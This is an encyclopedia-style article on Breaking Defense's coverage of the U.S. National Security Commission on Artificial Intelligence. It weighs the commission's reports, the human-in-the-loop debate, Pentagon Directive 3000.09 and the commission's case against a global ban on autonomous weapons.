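# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

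## Freedberg, Breaking Defense and the commission

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is an American journalist who covers military technology for Breaking Defense, an online trade publication about the Pentagon and its suppliers. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021 on what AI would mean for American security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission wanted the armed forces to adopt AI much faster, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Both positions concerned subjects Freedberg covers, but it is hard to attribute any particular story about the commission to him.

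### The reporter and his publication

Freedberg started covering defense in 1997 at National Journal, a Washington magazine about politics and policy. According to his Breaking Defense biography, he has written for the site since 2011 and was its deputy editor for the first decade, focusing especially on the US Army. He then became a contributing editor with a narrower beat that includes cyber, robotics and AI.

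Those dates mean Freedberg was at Breaking Defense from the start. The site opened in 2011 as AOL Defense, and Breaking Media, which publishes trade news for senior executives in several industries, bought it in 2013, according to a profile in Small Wars Journal. Most of the site's readers have a professional stake in defense, and some of its contributors are senior people in the industry. Its coverage therefore focuses heavily on which office would gain money or authority. For instance, when the commission proposed changes to Pentagon research in October 2020, Breaking Defense (2020) reported seven options for strengthening a single undersecretary's office.

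Freedberg covered AI among many other subjects. His page in mid-2021 listed stories on howitzer shells, frigates, radar jammers and a drone that had refueled a Navy fighter in midair. His AI coverage began before the commission did. Freedberg (2018), in *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, reported a warning by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig that human operators make a weak last safeguard. *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, published in September 2019, covered the views of Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces.

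Freedberg wrote regularly about the JAIC for Breaking Defense. He covered its plan to put a standard set of AI tools in the cloud for any Pentagon project to use. He also reported that an acting director had said "Google and many others" were now working with the center. This was news because Google had left Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to analyze drone video with machine learning, after its employees protested. Later he interviewed Lieutenant General Mike Groen, Shanahan's successor, who complained that many people still expected somebody to deliver "a big box of AI" to their desk.

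Freedberg's Army stories address human control more directly. Doug Matty, who directed the Army's AI task force, told Freedberg in a Breaking Defense story that keeping a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink". He said the mission went faster if the software showed an operator the right information with a suitable indication of confidence. Matty was describing his own program's demonstration, so his claim deserves some caution, but it bears on the common argument for autonomy that human approval takes time a soldier may not have.

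Freedberg has continued to cover AI. In October 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced him as Breaking Defense's in-house AI expert in a notice for its *The Pentagon Is Using Artificial Intelligence Right Now. Here’s How* (2025).

### How Congress set up the commission

Congress created the NSCAI in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. Lawmakers pass such an act every year to set Pentagon policy and authorize spending, and it is the usual vehicle for defense proposals of all kinds. The House Armed Services Committee regarded the panel as its own work. At a September 2020 hearing, the presiding member welcomed four commissioners from "a commission created by this committee", according to the House record.

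The commission's charter directed it to consider how the United States could keep a technological advantage in AI and machine learning related to national security. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes this passage. The act also listed research investment, workforce and education, data standards, ethics, and the risks of military AI, including risks under the law of armed conflict, so weapons and recruitment were part of the assignment from the beginning. The commission could only recommend changes in law or policy, and Congress, the president or a department had to make them.

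Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, two for each of six committees: armed services and intelligence in both chambers, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Commerce. Defense Secretary James Mattis chose two more, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross chose one. According to the list of members published by NSCAI, Republican Mac Thornberry nominated Schmidt and Democrat Jack Reed nominated Work.

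Several commissioners came from the largest technology companies. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, and Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google's cloud division. Schmidt no longer ran Google but was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, when The Washington Times (2019) covered the commission's first meeting that March. Others came from venture capital, universities and government laboratories, including Gilman Louie of the investment firm Alsop Louie Partners and Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. C4ISRNET (2019), a competitor of Breaking Defense, expected a panel with these members to reach conclusions the technology sector would like.

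Work had launched Project Maven while at the Pentagon, and as the commission's vice chair he was assessing a push for military AI that he had helped start.

### From the first report to the last

The commission issued proposals in batches before its final report, some with draft legislation attached so that Congress could put them straight into the next defense act.

- Late July 2019: the commission sent Congress its initial report, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.
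- 4 November 2019: NSCAI's *Interim Report* appeared, with preliminary judgments and a promise of full recommendations later.
- March 2020: NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* began the quarterly series. Reporters heard about them on 1 April, and the count in C4ISRNET's *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020) is 43 proposals.
- July 2020: NSCAI (2020) followed with its second-quarter recommendations, about 35 of them.
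- October 2020: the commissioners approved the third-quarter recommendations on 8 October, and NSCAI published them with a second interim report.
- January 2021: the commission released NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) for public comment and discussed it online on 25 and 26 January.
- 1 March 2021: the commissioners voted unanimously for the final report and sent it to Congress and the president, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).
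- October 2021: the commission closed. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, reported that the team behind the 756-page final report would carry on with Schmidt's backing.

As of November 2019, the final report was due in October 2020. By the autumn of 2020 the commission had moved its target to March 2021, which Schmidt told reporters would give the next administration, whoever won the election, time to settle in. He also said that the October batch of proposals was timed to influence that year's defense act, and that he wanted both presidential campaigns to have the ideas ready. After March 2021 the commission turned to lobbying for its proposals, work it called "implementation". The final report already contained draft bills and executive orders for this purpose.

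### What reporters could see

The commission met behind closed doors for more than a year after it began work. The Washington Times had to rely on a statement for its account of the first meeting, which said that officials had briefed the members on AI work at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. Reporters could not watch the commissioners debate or see what each outside group had submitted, but they could read the published reports and question the leaders. Schmidt, for example, took their questions in Arlington, Virginia, when the interim report was released.

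The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, sued the commission in September 2019 under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a panel that advises the government to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its working papers available. The government argued that one body could not fall under both laws. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed, ruling in December 2019 that the first law covered the commission and in June 2020 that the second did too.

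The interim report came out a month before the first ruling, so anyone writing about it in November 2019 had little beyond the text and the commissioners' own account of it. The January 2021 discussion of the draft and the vote on the final report were both public, and commissioners took questions from the media after the vote. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* acknowledges that the commissioners also received classified briefings, so part of the work was still not public.

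Greater access also led to a new kind of error. In October 2020, Breaking Defense initially reported that the commission wanted an "offensive approach" to Chinese and Russian disinformation, with a government center staffed by intelligence analysts to trace it. The proposal was in a draft that the commissioners had not approved. The site added a clarification to the story, but the summary on one of its topic pages still presents the proposal as the commission's recommendation.

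### The Breaking Defense stories

Three news stories and one commentary about the commission or its vice chair can be identified. The earliest story, Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019), describes the interim report as released the day before, which dates the story to 5 November. The commentary, CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019), welcomed much of the same report and also ran on Breaking Defense. Breaking Defense's *‘We May Be Losing The Race’ For AI With China* (2020), published in September, covered reforms that Work was urging in his own name at an industry conference. The third story, from October 2020, covered the third-quarter recommendations and drew on a conference call with Schmidt and Work.

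| Date | Story | Subject | Confirmed byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2019 | *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* | Interim report | None |
| 6 November 2019 | *Artificial Intel* | Interim report | None; commentary, not staff news |
| September 2020 | *‘We May Be Losing The Race’ For AI With China* | Work's proposals for the Pentagon | None |
| October 2020 | *NatSec AI Commission Urges New Vice Prez-Led Council* | Third-quarter recommendations | None |

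None of the four is confirmed as Freedberg's. The archived copies of the three news stories have no byline. Given his beat, he might have written any of them, but so might other journalists at the site, so the credit has to go to Breaking Defense. He certainly wrote the reporting around the commission: the Danzig story, the Shanahan story, and the articles on the JAIC and the Army.

The list also ends before the January 2021 draft and the final report, as no Breaking Defense story on either has turned up. The topic page that carries the 2019 and October 2020 stories has nothing on either document, but it also omits the September 2020 story about Work, so it is an unreliable record of what the site published. Other outlets covered both. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported on the January discussion for Reuters in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, and Defense One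 (2021) covered the final report, which Catz called a "wake-up call".

### Autonomy, the loop and the 2012 directive

Much of the coverage depends on the difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which people often confuse. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, as reported in War on the Rocks, is nearly the same. A guided missile is only semi-autonomous if a person chooses its target, however sophisticated its steering.

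With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force before it happens. A weapon that always waits for this approval is not operating as an autonomous weapon system. In a middle position, often called a human "on" the loop, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.

Pentagon officials have often used the phrase "in the loop" to reassure the public, but their written policy set a different standard. The department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and it applied throughout the commission's existence. It called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that CounterPunch quotes in an opinion piece on the commission. The directive did not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each shot.

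Suppose a ship's captain expects a missile attack and switches on a defensive gun that finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Nobody approves each shot, so there is no human in the loop. But the captain has still used judgment in deciding whether the threat is real, whether friendly aircraft are nearby, and how long to leave the gun on, and that could be enough to satisfy the 2012 directive.

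The directive required senior Pentagon officials to review certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces used them, in addition to the legal and technical checks that apply to every weapon. The 2012 text exempted some systems from this extra review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defenses like the ship's gun, provided that they did not select people as targets. The directive therefore required two high-level reviews for a new weapon that would select human targets on its own, but did not ban it.

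## The interim report of November 2019 and human control of weapons

The day after the commission released its interim report, Breaking Defense covered it under the headline *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (DoD is the Department of Defense). The story has no confirmed byline. The headline overstated the report, in which the commissioners asked the country to study autonomous operations but wrote that they had not yet reached a judgment on lethal autonomous weapons.

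### What Breaking Defense reported

The Breaking Defense article opened by reporting the commission's view that the military should adopt AI urgently without letting debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development". The quoted words are the commission's, but Breaking Defense added "human control". In the original passage, the commissioners listed things they thought everyone wanted, such as reliable systems and thresholds for testing. They then wrote that some disagreements would remain and that they feared debate would paralyze AI development, but they did not name the disagreements there. Human control is a reasonable guess, since they put autonomous weapons on a list of disputed subjects later in the report.

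The story then called the report's defense of autonomous military systems "full-throated" and predicted controversy in Congress. The rest was mostly quotation and was fair to the commission. It included the commissioners' statement that they were not "glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" and their argument that AI could make attacks more discriminating and so spare civilians.

Breaking Defense reported that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, had nearly doubled in a year to 113 organizations in 57 countries, and that 90 governments had called for negotiations toward some kind of ban. The story also cited the Congressional Research Service, which had found wide agreement at the United Nations on keeping "appropriate levels of human judgement" over lethal autonomous weapons, but no agreement on a ban. The quoted phrase is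 nearly the same as the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so a government could accept the principle and still build the weapons.

The story did not mention that the commission had been in touch with the campaign. An appendix to the interim report lists the organizations that NSCAI staff consulted between March and October 2019. The list includes Human Rights Watch, on the campaign's behalf, and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

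### Seven principles and five lines of effort

Weapons take up a small part of the interim report. Its core is a set of seven principles on which all the commissioners agreed:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
2. Adopting AI for defense and security is an urgent national imperative.
3. Company leaders and government officials share responsibility for Americans' welfare and security.
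4. People are still essential, which means training Americans and attracting skilled immigrants.
5. The country must preserve free inquiry, so any restrictions on technology should be narrow.
6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American use of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

The commissioners also set out five lines of effort for the government: invest in research, apply AI to national security missions, train and recruit talent, protect and build on American technological advantages, and organize international cooperation. They gave "initial consensus judgments" under each. Those on national security missions are mostly complaints about bureaucracy, such as slow purchasing, inaccessible data and promising experiments that never became established programs. The commissioners did not call for autonomous weapons in any of these judgments.

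NSCAI wrote that it was "not yet in a position to make final recommendations", suggest major reorganizations or rank investments by cost. Breaking Defense also reported this, but late in its story. In a July 2020 memo, NSCAI described the interim report as a statement of principles and a research agenda. It also admitted to writing ethical guidelines "while many of the implications remain hypothetical".

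### From autonomous operations to autonomous weapons

The sentence that Breaking Defense emphasized in its lead comes from the second principle. NSCAI wrote that, given what its competitors were doing, the United States must "examine AI through a military lens", including "concepts for AI-enabled autonomous operations". This does not endorse autonomous weapons, because examining a concept means studying how forces might use a capability, and the study can end in a decision not to use it. Many autonomous operations also involve no weapon. A drone can scout, a truck can carry supplies, and software can block a cyberattack, all without a person approving each step. "Consider" is a fair paraphrase of "examine", but nothing in the passage corresponds to "truly autonomous weapons".

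Other parts of the interim report come closer to the headline. The commissioners predicted that AI would bring "a new generation of semi-autonomous and autonomous combat systems", and they listed cyber and physical weapons among the uses for autonomy. They imagined an unmanned vessel hunting enemy submarines for months. They also wanted autonomous systems that could keep operating while an enemy attacked communication links. If those systems are armed, this is hard to reconcile with a human in the loop, because a person who has lost contact with a weapon cannot approve its shots. In a technical appendix they went further, writing that machines would have to make the decision where the "decision loop is too short" for people. Their examples were cyber defense and defense against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

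Right after the prediction about combat systems, NSCAI addressed lethal autonomous weapons by name. The commissioners wanted to hear different sides of the issue "before attempting to reach consensus judgments". Near the end of the report, they acknowledged disagreement over the ethics of such weapons and promised to provide a clear point of view. Breaking Defense left out both statements. The first is the most direct evidence against its headline and makes "full-throated" even harder to defend. The commissioners plainly leaned toward more autonomy in the armed forces, but they had deliberately not yet taken a position on lethal autonomous weapons, although the headline suggested they had.

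The commissioners were also more cautious about nuclear weapons than the story suggested. NSCAI was considering whether the United States could seek agreements with China, Russia and others to prohibit the use of AI to authorize a nuclear launch. The commissioners doubted that anyone could verify such a promise, but thought a shared norm might still be worth exploring. Breaking Defense noted that some American commanders were reluctant to trust AI with anything nuclear, but did not mention the possible agreements.

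### The missing phrase and the missing directive

Breaking Defense correctly identified two omissions in the interim report. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears, and Directive 3000.09 appears only in a note.

The absence of the phrase "human in the loop" matters less than it may seem. Freedberg noted that the phrase oversimplifies Pentagon policy, so a commission that promised a human in the loop would have promised more than the Pentagon did. The commissioners instead described a general wish for people to "remain responsible for the outcomes" of using AI. The ship's captain with the automatic gun would meet that standard without approving each shot. NSCAI relied on this distinction between responsibility for outcomes and approval of each shot in its final report.

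It is odder that the interim report barely mentions the directive. The note to the sentence about the uses of autonomy, including weapons, mostly describes a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which urged the department to adopt autonomous capabilities faster. NSCAI then added one sentence stating that a directive governs autonomy in weapons, and cited it, but did not explain what the directive required, including the two high-level reviews. Since the commissioners feared that debate was holding AI back, they had good reason to discuss whether the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons was holding it back too.

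Breaking Defense called the policy "DoD Instruction 3000.9", but it is DoD Directive 3000.09, and an instruction is a different type of Pentagon document. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, though it is awkward in a passage about other people's neglect of the policy.

The commission's next set of proposals, released in April 2020, did not mention the directive either, according to C4ISRNET. The proposals did address ethics in other ways, such as mandatory training for the AI workforce on the technology's limits. On the day they were released, Work told reporters that AI and "AI enabled autonomy" would provide the greatest military advantage in future. C4ISRNET had reported in 2019 that AI leaders, including Work, were debating whether the directive was still relevant. Perhaps the commissioners avoided the subject because they had not settled that debate among themselves, but this is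 speculation.

### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

How much these omissions matter depends on how much protection a human in the loop provides. Freedberg's June 2018 story on Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, gives reasons to think it provides little. Danzig had just written *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report on how militaries lose control of complex technology. In its summary, he judged keeping a human in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit".

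Freedberg's main argument is that operators depend on computers for their information. Apart from some light infantry, modern forces see most of a battle on screens. Computers combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a picture, which the operator uses to make decisions. Freedberg imagined software that mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. The operator, though in the loop throughout, would see insurgents, have little time to check, and approve the strike. This weakens Doug Matty's assurance to Freedberg that approval need not take long if the software shows the operator the right information, because an operator who depends on the software for the facts has no independent way to tell whether they are right.

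Testing would catch some of these errors. But Danzig told Freedberg that civilian developers have an advantage in testing, because they can try out a self-driving car on public roads, while no military can fully rehearse what an enemy will do. Some failures will therefore first appear in battle.

A different kind of failure occurs when a machine needs a person to take over suddenly. Freedberg (2017), in *Artificial Stupidity*, had already written about people who could not switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. In the Danzig story he returned to two cases:

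- During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of a Patriot air defense system misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not override it in time, and the missile killed both crew members. The Army ordered Patriot units to stop using automatic mode, but one unit switched it back on after misunderstanding an order, and a US Navy pilot died.
- On Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot to switch off. The junior pilot at the controls apparently panicked and pulled up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died.

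The Patriot case is weaker evidence than it looks. Freedberg called the operator a human in the loop, but the operator was only *on* the loop. The deaths therefore show the danger of relying on a supervisor to intervene, and the Army responded by giving people more control. The argument about screens is stronger because it applies even when a weapon waits for approval.

Danzig's largest example is the outbreak of the First World War. Railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization pressured each government to move before its rivals. The Kaiser had full authority to decide, but he had no workable alternative to Germany's war plan. The plan was so intricate that when he asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no, because changing it would throw the army into chaos.

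Danzig still did not recommend taking people out of the loop. He wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start, much as governments had placed nuclear weapons under physical controls and treaties. One option was an off switch like the one that shut down Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear program, after a set time. He also urged more use of red teams, outsiders who look for flaws in a system. Because rivals would probably steal or copy whatever the United States built, he wanted the country to work with China and Russia to reduce the risk of accidents, as it had with Moscow on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

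Danzig's report also reproduced a checklist by Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the research agency for the intelligence services. Before starting a program, Matheny asked how soon a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret developing it if someone leaked or stole it.

By November 2019 Matheny was one of the 15 commissioners. NSCAI cited Danzig's report in three notes to its interim report, on accidents, officials' limited understanding of new technology, and safety talks with other countries. The interim report includes some of his remedies, including more investment in testing and possible cooperation with China and Russia on AI safety, but does not take up his doubts about the human in the loop.

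Danzig and NSCAI differed mainly over timing. Danzig thought it would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, to regain control of a technology once the military depended on it. NSCAI accepted that speed and safety were in tension, but saw a benefit in fielding AI early and improving it with feedback from users. It warned against letting technical hurdles become "excuses for inaction". Early fielding seems sensible for software that schedules aircraft maintenance, but it is much riskier for a weapon that selects its own targets, because users could learn of a flaw only after the weapon had killed the wrong people. The commissioners wrote that testing was more important in national security than elsewhere, but they did not say which systems should wait for it.

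### How other outlets covered the release

Other coverage of the report had a different emphasis. HSToday quoted Schmidt on the economy and America's position in the world, then listed the five lines of effort. ASIS International's *AI Commission Charts Pathway Forward for U.S* went through each of the five.

The clearest contrast with Breaking Defense is *The U.S. needs to “get AI right” — and fast — says government group*, published later in November by the public records site MuckRock. It opened with the warning that China, private industry and foreign adversaries could gain at America's expense. It then covered research funding, the shortage of university teachers and the poor quality of military data, and discussed autonomous weapons only near the end. The space it gave each topic is closer to the balance of the interim report, although MuckRock made a factual error of its own, giving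 China's target date for world leadership in AI as 2040 instead of 2030.

MuckRock also interviewed people outside the commission, including Ryan Budish of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Budish was unimpressed by the seven principles. He saw "an enormous glut" of such lists and thought the hard part was turning them into practical steps. On that view, Breaking Defense had read too much into a fairly ordinary statement of principles.

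Clare Conboy of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots disagreed. Conboy wrote to MuckRock that the report held enough "alarming content" that "we can see where it is going". The campaign expected to meet members of the commission in early December. Conboy and Breaking Defense both went beyond what the commissioners had written, but they were right about the commission's direction, since NSCAI declined to support a global ban in its final report.

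## The commission's case against banning autonomous weapons

In 2019 the commissioners had put off judging lethal autonomous weapons. By March 2021 they had made up their minds. Chapter 4 of the final report, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, contains four judgments:

1. If a human commander or operator authorizes their use, properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.
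2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that American autonomous weapons are safe and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

No story by Freedberg on the commission's opposition to a ban has turned up. Breaking Defense covered the underlying dispute in 2017, when Work was still at the Pentagon, and again in 2023, but neither story has a confirmed byline.

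### What a person has to authorize

The commission's legal argument relies on three requirements. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, and the commission expected better target recognition to reduce mistakes. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage, a judgment the commission left to a human commander. Accountability requires that a person answer for the weapon's development, testing and use.

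Once a person authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, NSCAI wrote, the weapon can complete the remaining steps without a human approving each shot, and people are still accountable. How many steps it can take alone depends on the threat, the time available and how predictable the weapon is. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city may need approval more often than one underwater or in space, where conditions change less and there are fewer civilians. On some missions the weapon would have to pause at set points until a person reviewed its status and authorized the next action. NSCAI called a rule requiring approval of every step "neither realistic nor desirable", and warned that such a rule could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons.

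The judgment depends on the weapon working properly and the commander using it properly. Few people would deny that a weapon can comply with the law under those conditions. The dispute is over whether anyone can meet them. In a note, NSCAI wrote that a commander is "clearly accountable" for a well-tested system that correctly carries out the commander's intent. On the harder case of a weapon that does something the commander did not intend, NSCAI said only that states must design, test and use autonomous weapons properly and have procedures to ensure individual accountability.

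A March 2021 reply in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, set out the views of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom, where or when it will strike. Machine learning makes this worse if even the developers cannot explain how the weapon picks targets. During the commission's consultations, the Red Cross had suggested strictly limiting the types of autonomous weapons and the situations in which forces use them, and requiring that people supervise them and be able to switch them off. In comparing cities with the open ocean, NSCAI accepts part of this reasoning, but it leaves the limits to each military's designers and planners.

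### Work's "moral imperative"

Work defended autonomous weapons on moral as well as legal grounds. When the commission discussed its draft in January 2021, he said they were expected to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and so to reduce casualties from misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," Dastin and Dave quoted him as saying.

The final report's main evidence is a 2018 study by Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization. According to NSCAI, the study indicated that misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Better identification could therefore save many lives. But the figure does not show that a machine would identify targets better than a soldier, and NSCAI cited no comparison of their error rates. The figure also does not show that the weapon should act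 alone. Software that recognizes a hospital could warn a pilot, who would still decide whether to fire. As Just Security pointed out, the limits that the Red Cross wanted would allow this kind of help.

Danzig's argument complicates the comparison, because a pilot who depends on software for the facts may add little protection. But it is an equally strong reason not to trust the software alone. Just Security also applied Work's phrase to the opposite view, suggesting that the moral imperative might be to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly.

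Work had been more restrictive as deputy secretary of defense. "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit," he told an AI conference in May 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*. He described a weapon that people would launch with a list of five targets in order of priority, without having to approve each shot. If it could not find the fifth, it would dive into the ocean or destroy itself rather than choose another.

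The final report kept the idea of approving a group of targets in advance but dropped the refusal to let weapons choose. The commission defended autonomous weapons as a class, and by the Pentagon's definition such weapons select their own targets. Work had left room for this change by ruling out such weapons only "at this time". In a later call with reporters, he said that Western militaries see AI mainly as a way to help people make better decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. That view fits the Afghanistan figure better than the case for autonomy does.

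In the 2017 speech, Work relied on testing to show that machines would do what their operators expected, "reliably and repeatedly". He also said nobody had yet connected enough AI systems to see how they would interact, and American forces would not see some enemy advances until they fought them. Danzig later made the same point about the limits of testing. Breaking Defense raised the separate concern that a military waiting for human permission to fire might lose to one that doesn't wait. This fear of less restrained rivals was central to the commission's case.

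### The Pentagon's procedures and its rivals'

NSCAI was confident in the Pentagon because of its several layers of review. Lawyers check every new weapon against the law of armed conflict, and a standing working group considers legal questions about new technology. Commanders also have lawyers to advise them on the use of force. Directive 3000.09 adds two high-level reviews for autonomous weapons. NSCAI wrote that the Red Cross had "lauded" the strength and transparency of the American system, but the passage it quoted only lists the United States as one of eight countries that had a legal review process and had shared the documents establishing it. The list dates from 2006, six years before the directive.

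Outsiders also have little way to check how the Pentagon uses these procedures. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that both the 2012 directive and its 2023 replacement let the deputy secretary waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In January 2023, groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about the history of the process. According to Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator, the Pentagon replied that it could not comment on specific weapons. The commission's phrase "capable of ensuring" therefore describes what the procedures could do rather than their record.

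The evidence about rivals is weaker. Russia and China had published nothing like the directive, and NSCAI inferred that they "likely do not have" equivalent procedures. It cited Russia's use of poorly performing ground robots in Syria, and a Chinese armed drone, the Blowfish A3, which its maker advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a weapon can do, and a secretive government may have rules it has not published. But the commission concluded only that there was little evidence of such procedures, which seems right.

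NSCAI recognized that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave people less time to intervene. In the January 2021 debate, the commissioner from Microsoft warned that pressure to build fast-reacting machines could escalate conflicts. The United States also faces that pressure. Wareham told Dastin and Dave that the commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investments "only serves to encourage arms races".

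### Definition, verification, compliance and cost

The commission gave several reasons for opposing a treaty. The first was that governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might be too vague or might restrict weapons that the United States already used. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) supports this concern, noting that a broad definition could include a landmine, while a narrow Chinese one covered only indiscriminate weapons that nobody could oversee or shut off. Air defenses with automatic modes, such as the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, fall between the two.

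But a treaty does not have to ban everything it defines. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) set out the campaign's proposal to regulate all weapons that use sensors to select and attack targets. The proposal would ban only those that always operate without meaningful human control and those that select people using data such as weight, heat or sound. Others would remain legal if people kept control of them, which could allow supervised missile defenses. NSCAI argued against a much broader ban than the campaign had proposed, one on "AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems".

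Human Rights Watch also cited the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before anyone had used such weapons. The ban has not stopped surgeons from using lasers or armed forces from aiming them at equipment. The precedent is limited because, as Human Rights Watch conceded, blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon than autonomous weapons. "Meaningful human control" also needs a definition, but so does "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the directive that NSCAI endorsed.

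Verification is a harder problem for supporters of a treaty. An inspector can recognize a landmine, but two drones that look identical might differ only in whether their software waits for human approval. NSCAI concluded that inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and that governments would be unlikely to allow this because it would expose their weapons. Yet the commission did not consider verification essential in every case. It wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, despite the doubts about verification it had expressed in 2019. It argued that each country would have less reason to build a risky automated system if it believed the others were not building one.

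NSCAI also predicted that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". On its own, this argument would also count against existing arms treaties. The Soviet Union joined the convention banning biological weapons and ran a large secret program to make them, but the United States stayed in the convention. A treaty can still restrain the countries that comply and give them grounds to act against those that don't. It can also stigmatize a weapon, and Human Rights Watch argued that this stigma can influence even governments that never join. NSCAI doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons would put political pressure on the worst offenders, but it wanted a "strong international pressure campaign" against Russia and China if they refused the nuclear pledge.

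These cases differ in how much the United States would give up. It had renounced biological weapons before the convention existed, and the nuclear pledge would only confirm its current policy. A ban on autonomous weapons would deprive it of a capability that the commissioners thought might decide battles. The risk of Russia or China cheating is a strong objection only if the weapons are so useful that being the side without them would be dangerous. The case against a treaty therefore depends mostly on the weapons' military value, which is the hardest part for outsiders to judge.

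NSCAI also worried that if allies joined a treaty and the United States did not, allied and American forces would find it harder to fight together. It noted in 2021 that no ally with a mutual defense agreement had expressed support for a ban. By November 2026, Belgium, a NATO member, was one of seven countries proposing negotiations on limits, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the worry applies only if the United States stays out, so it is a reason to keep allies from joining alone, not an objection to a treaty that Washington might sign.

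Some critics attacked the commission's membership. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, said the commission was full of technology companies "looking for a big chunk of the US defense budget" (The Next Web, *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls*, 2021). That was an exaggeration, since the commissioners also included academics and government scientists. Some members did have a conflict of interest, but that does not refute the commissioners' arguments about verification.

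### What the commission proposed instead

The commission's most specific alternative to a ban was for the United States to declare publicly that only people could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to repeat this in the Pentagon's next review of nuclear policy. AI could still help with early warning. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate a launch, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make a similar commitment. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

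NSCAI also wanted talks on how AI could cause a conflict to escalate, using an existing security dialogue with Russia and a new one with China. These might lead to an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships. The countries could also build in "tripwires" to stop certain kinds of escalation until a person intervened. Some of these ideas came from the commission's critics. In November 2020, the Arms Control Association organized a discussion between arms control experts and commission representatives. The experts asked for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with both countries, and the final report includes all three in some form.

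NSCAI's other proposals were to develop standards with allies for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons, and to research verification and ways to prevent the weapons' spread. To help with verification, for example, a weapon might keep authenticated records of its operation, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. NSCAI noted that in the 1970s the United States had shared with the Soviet Union a technology for preventing unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but the commission was not sure that AI had an equivalent.

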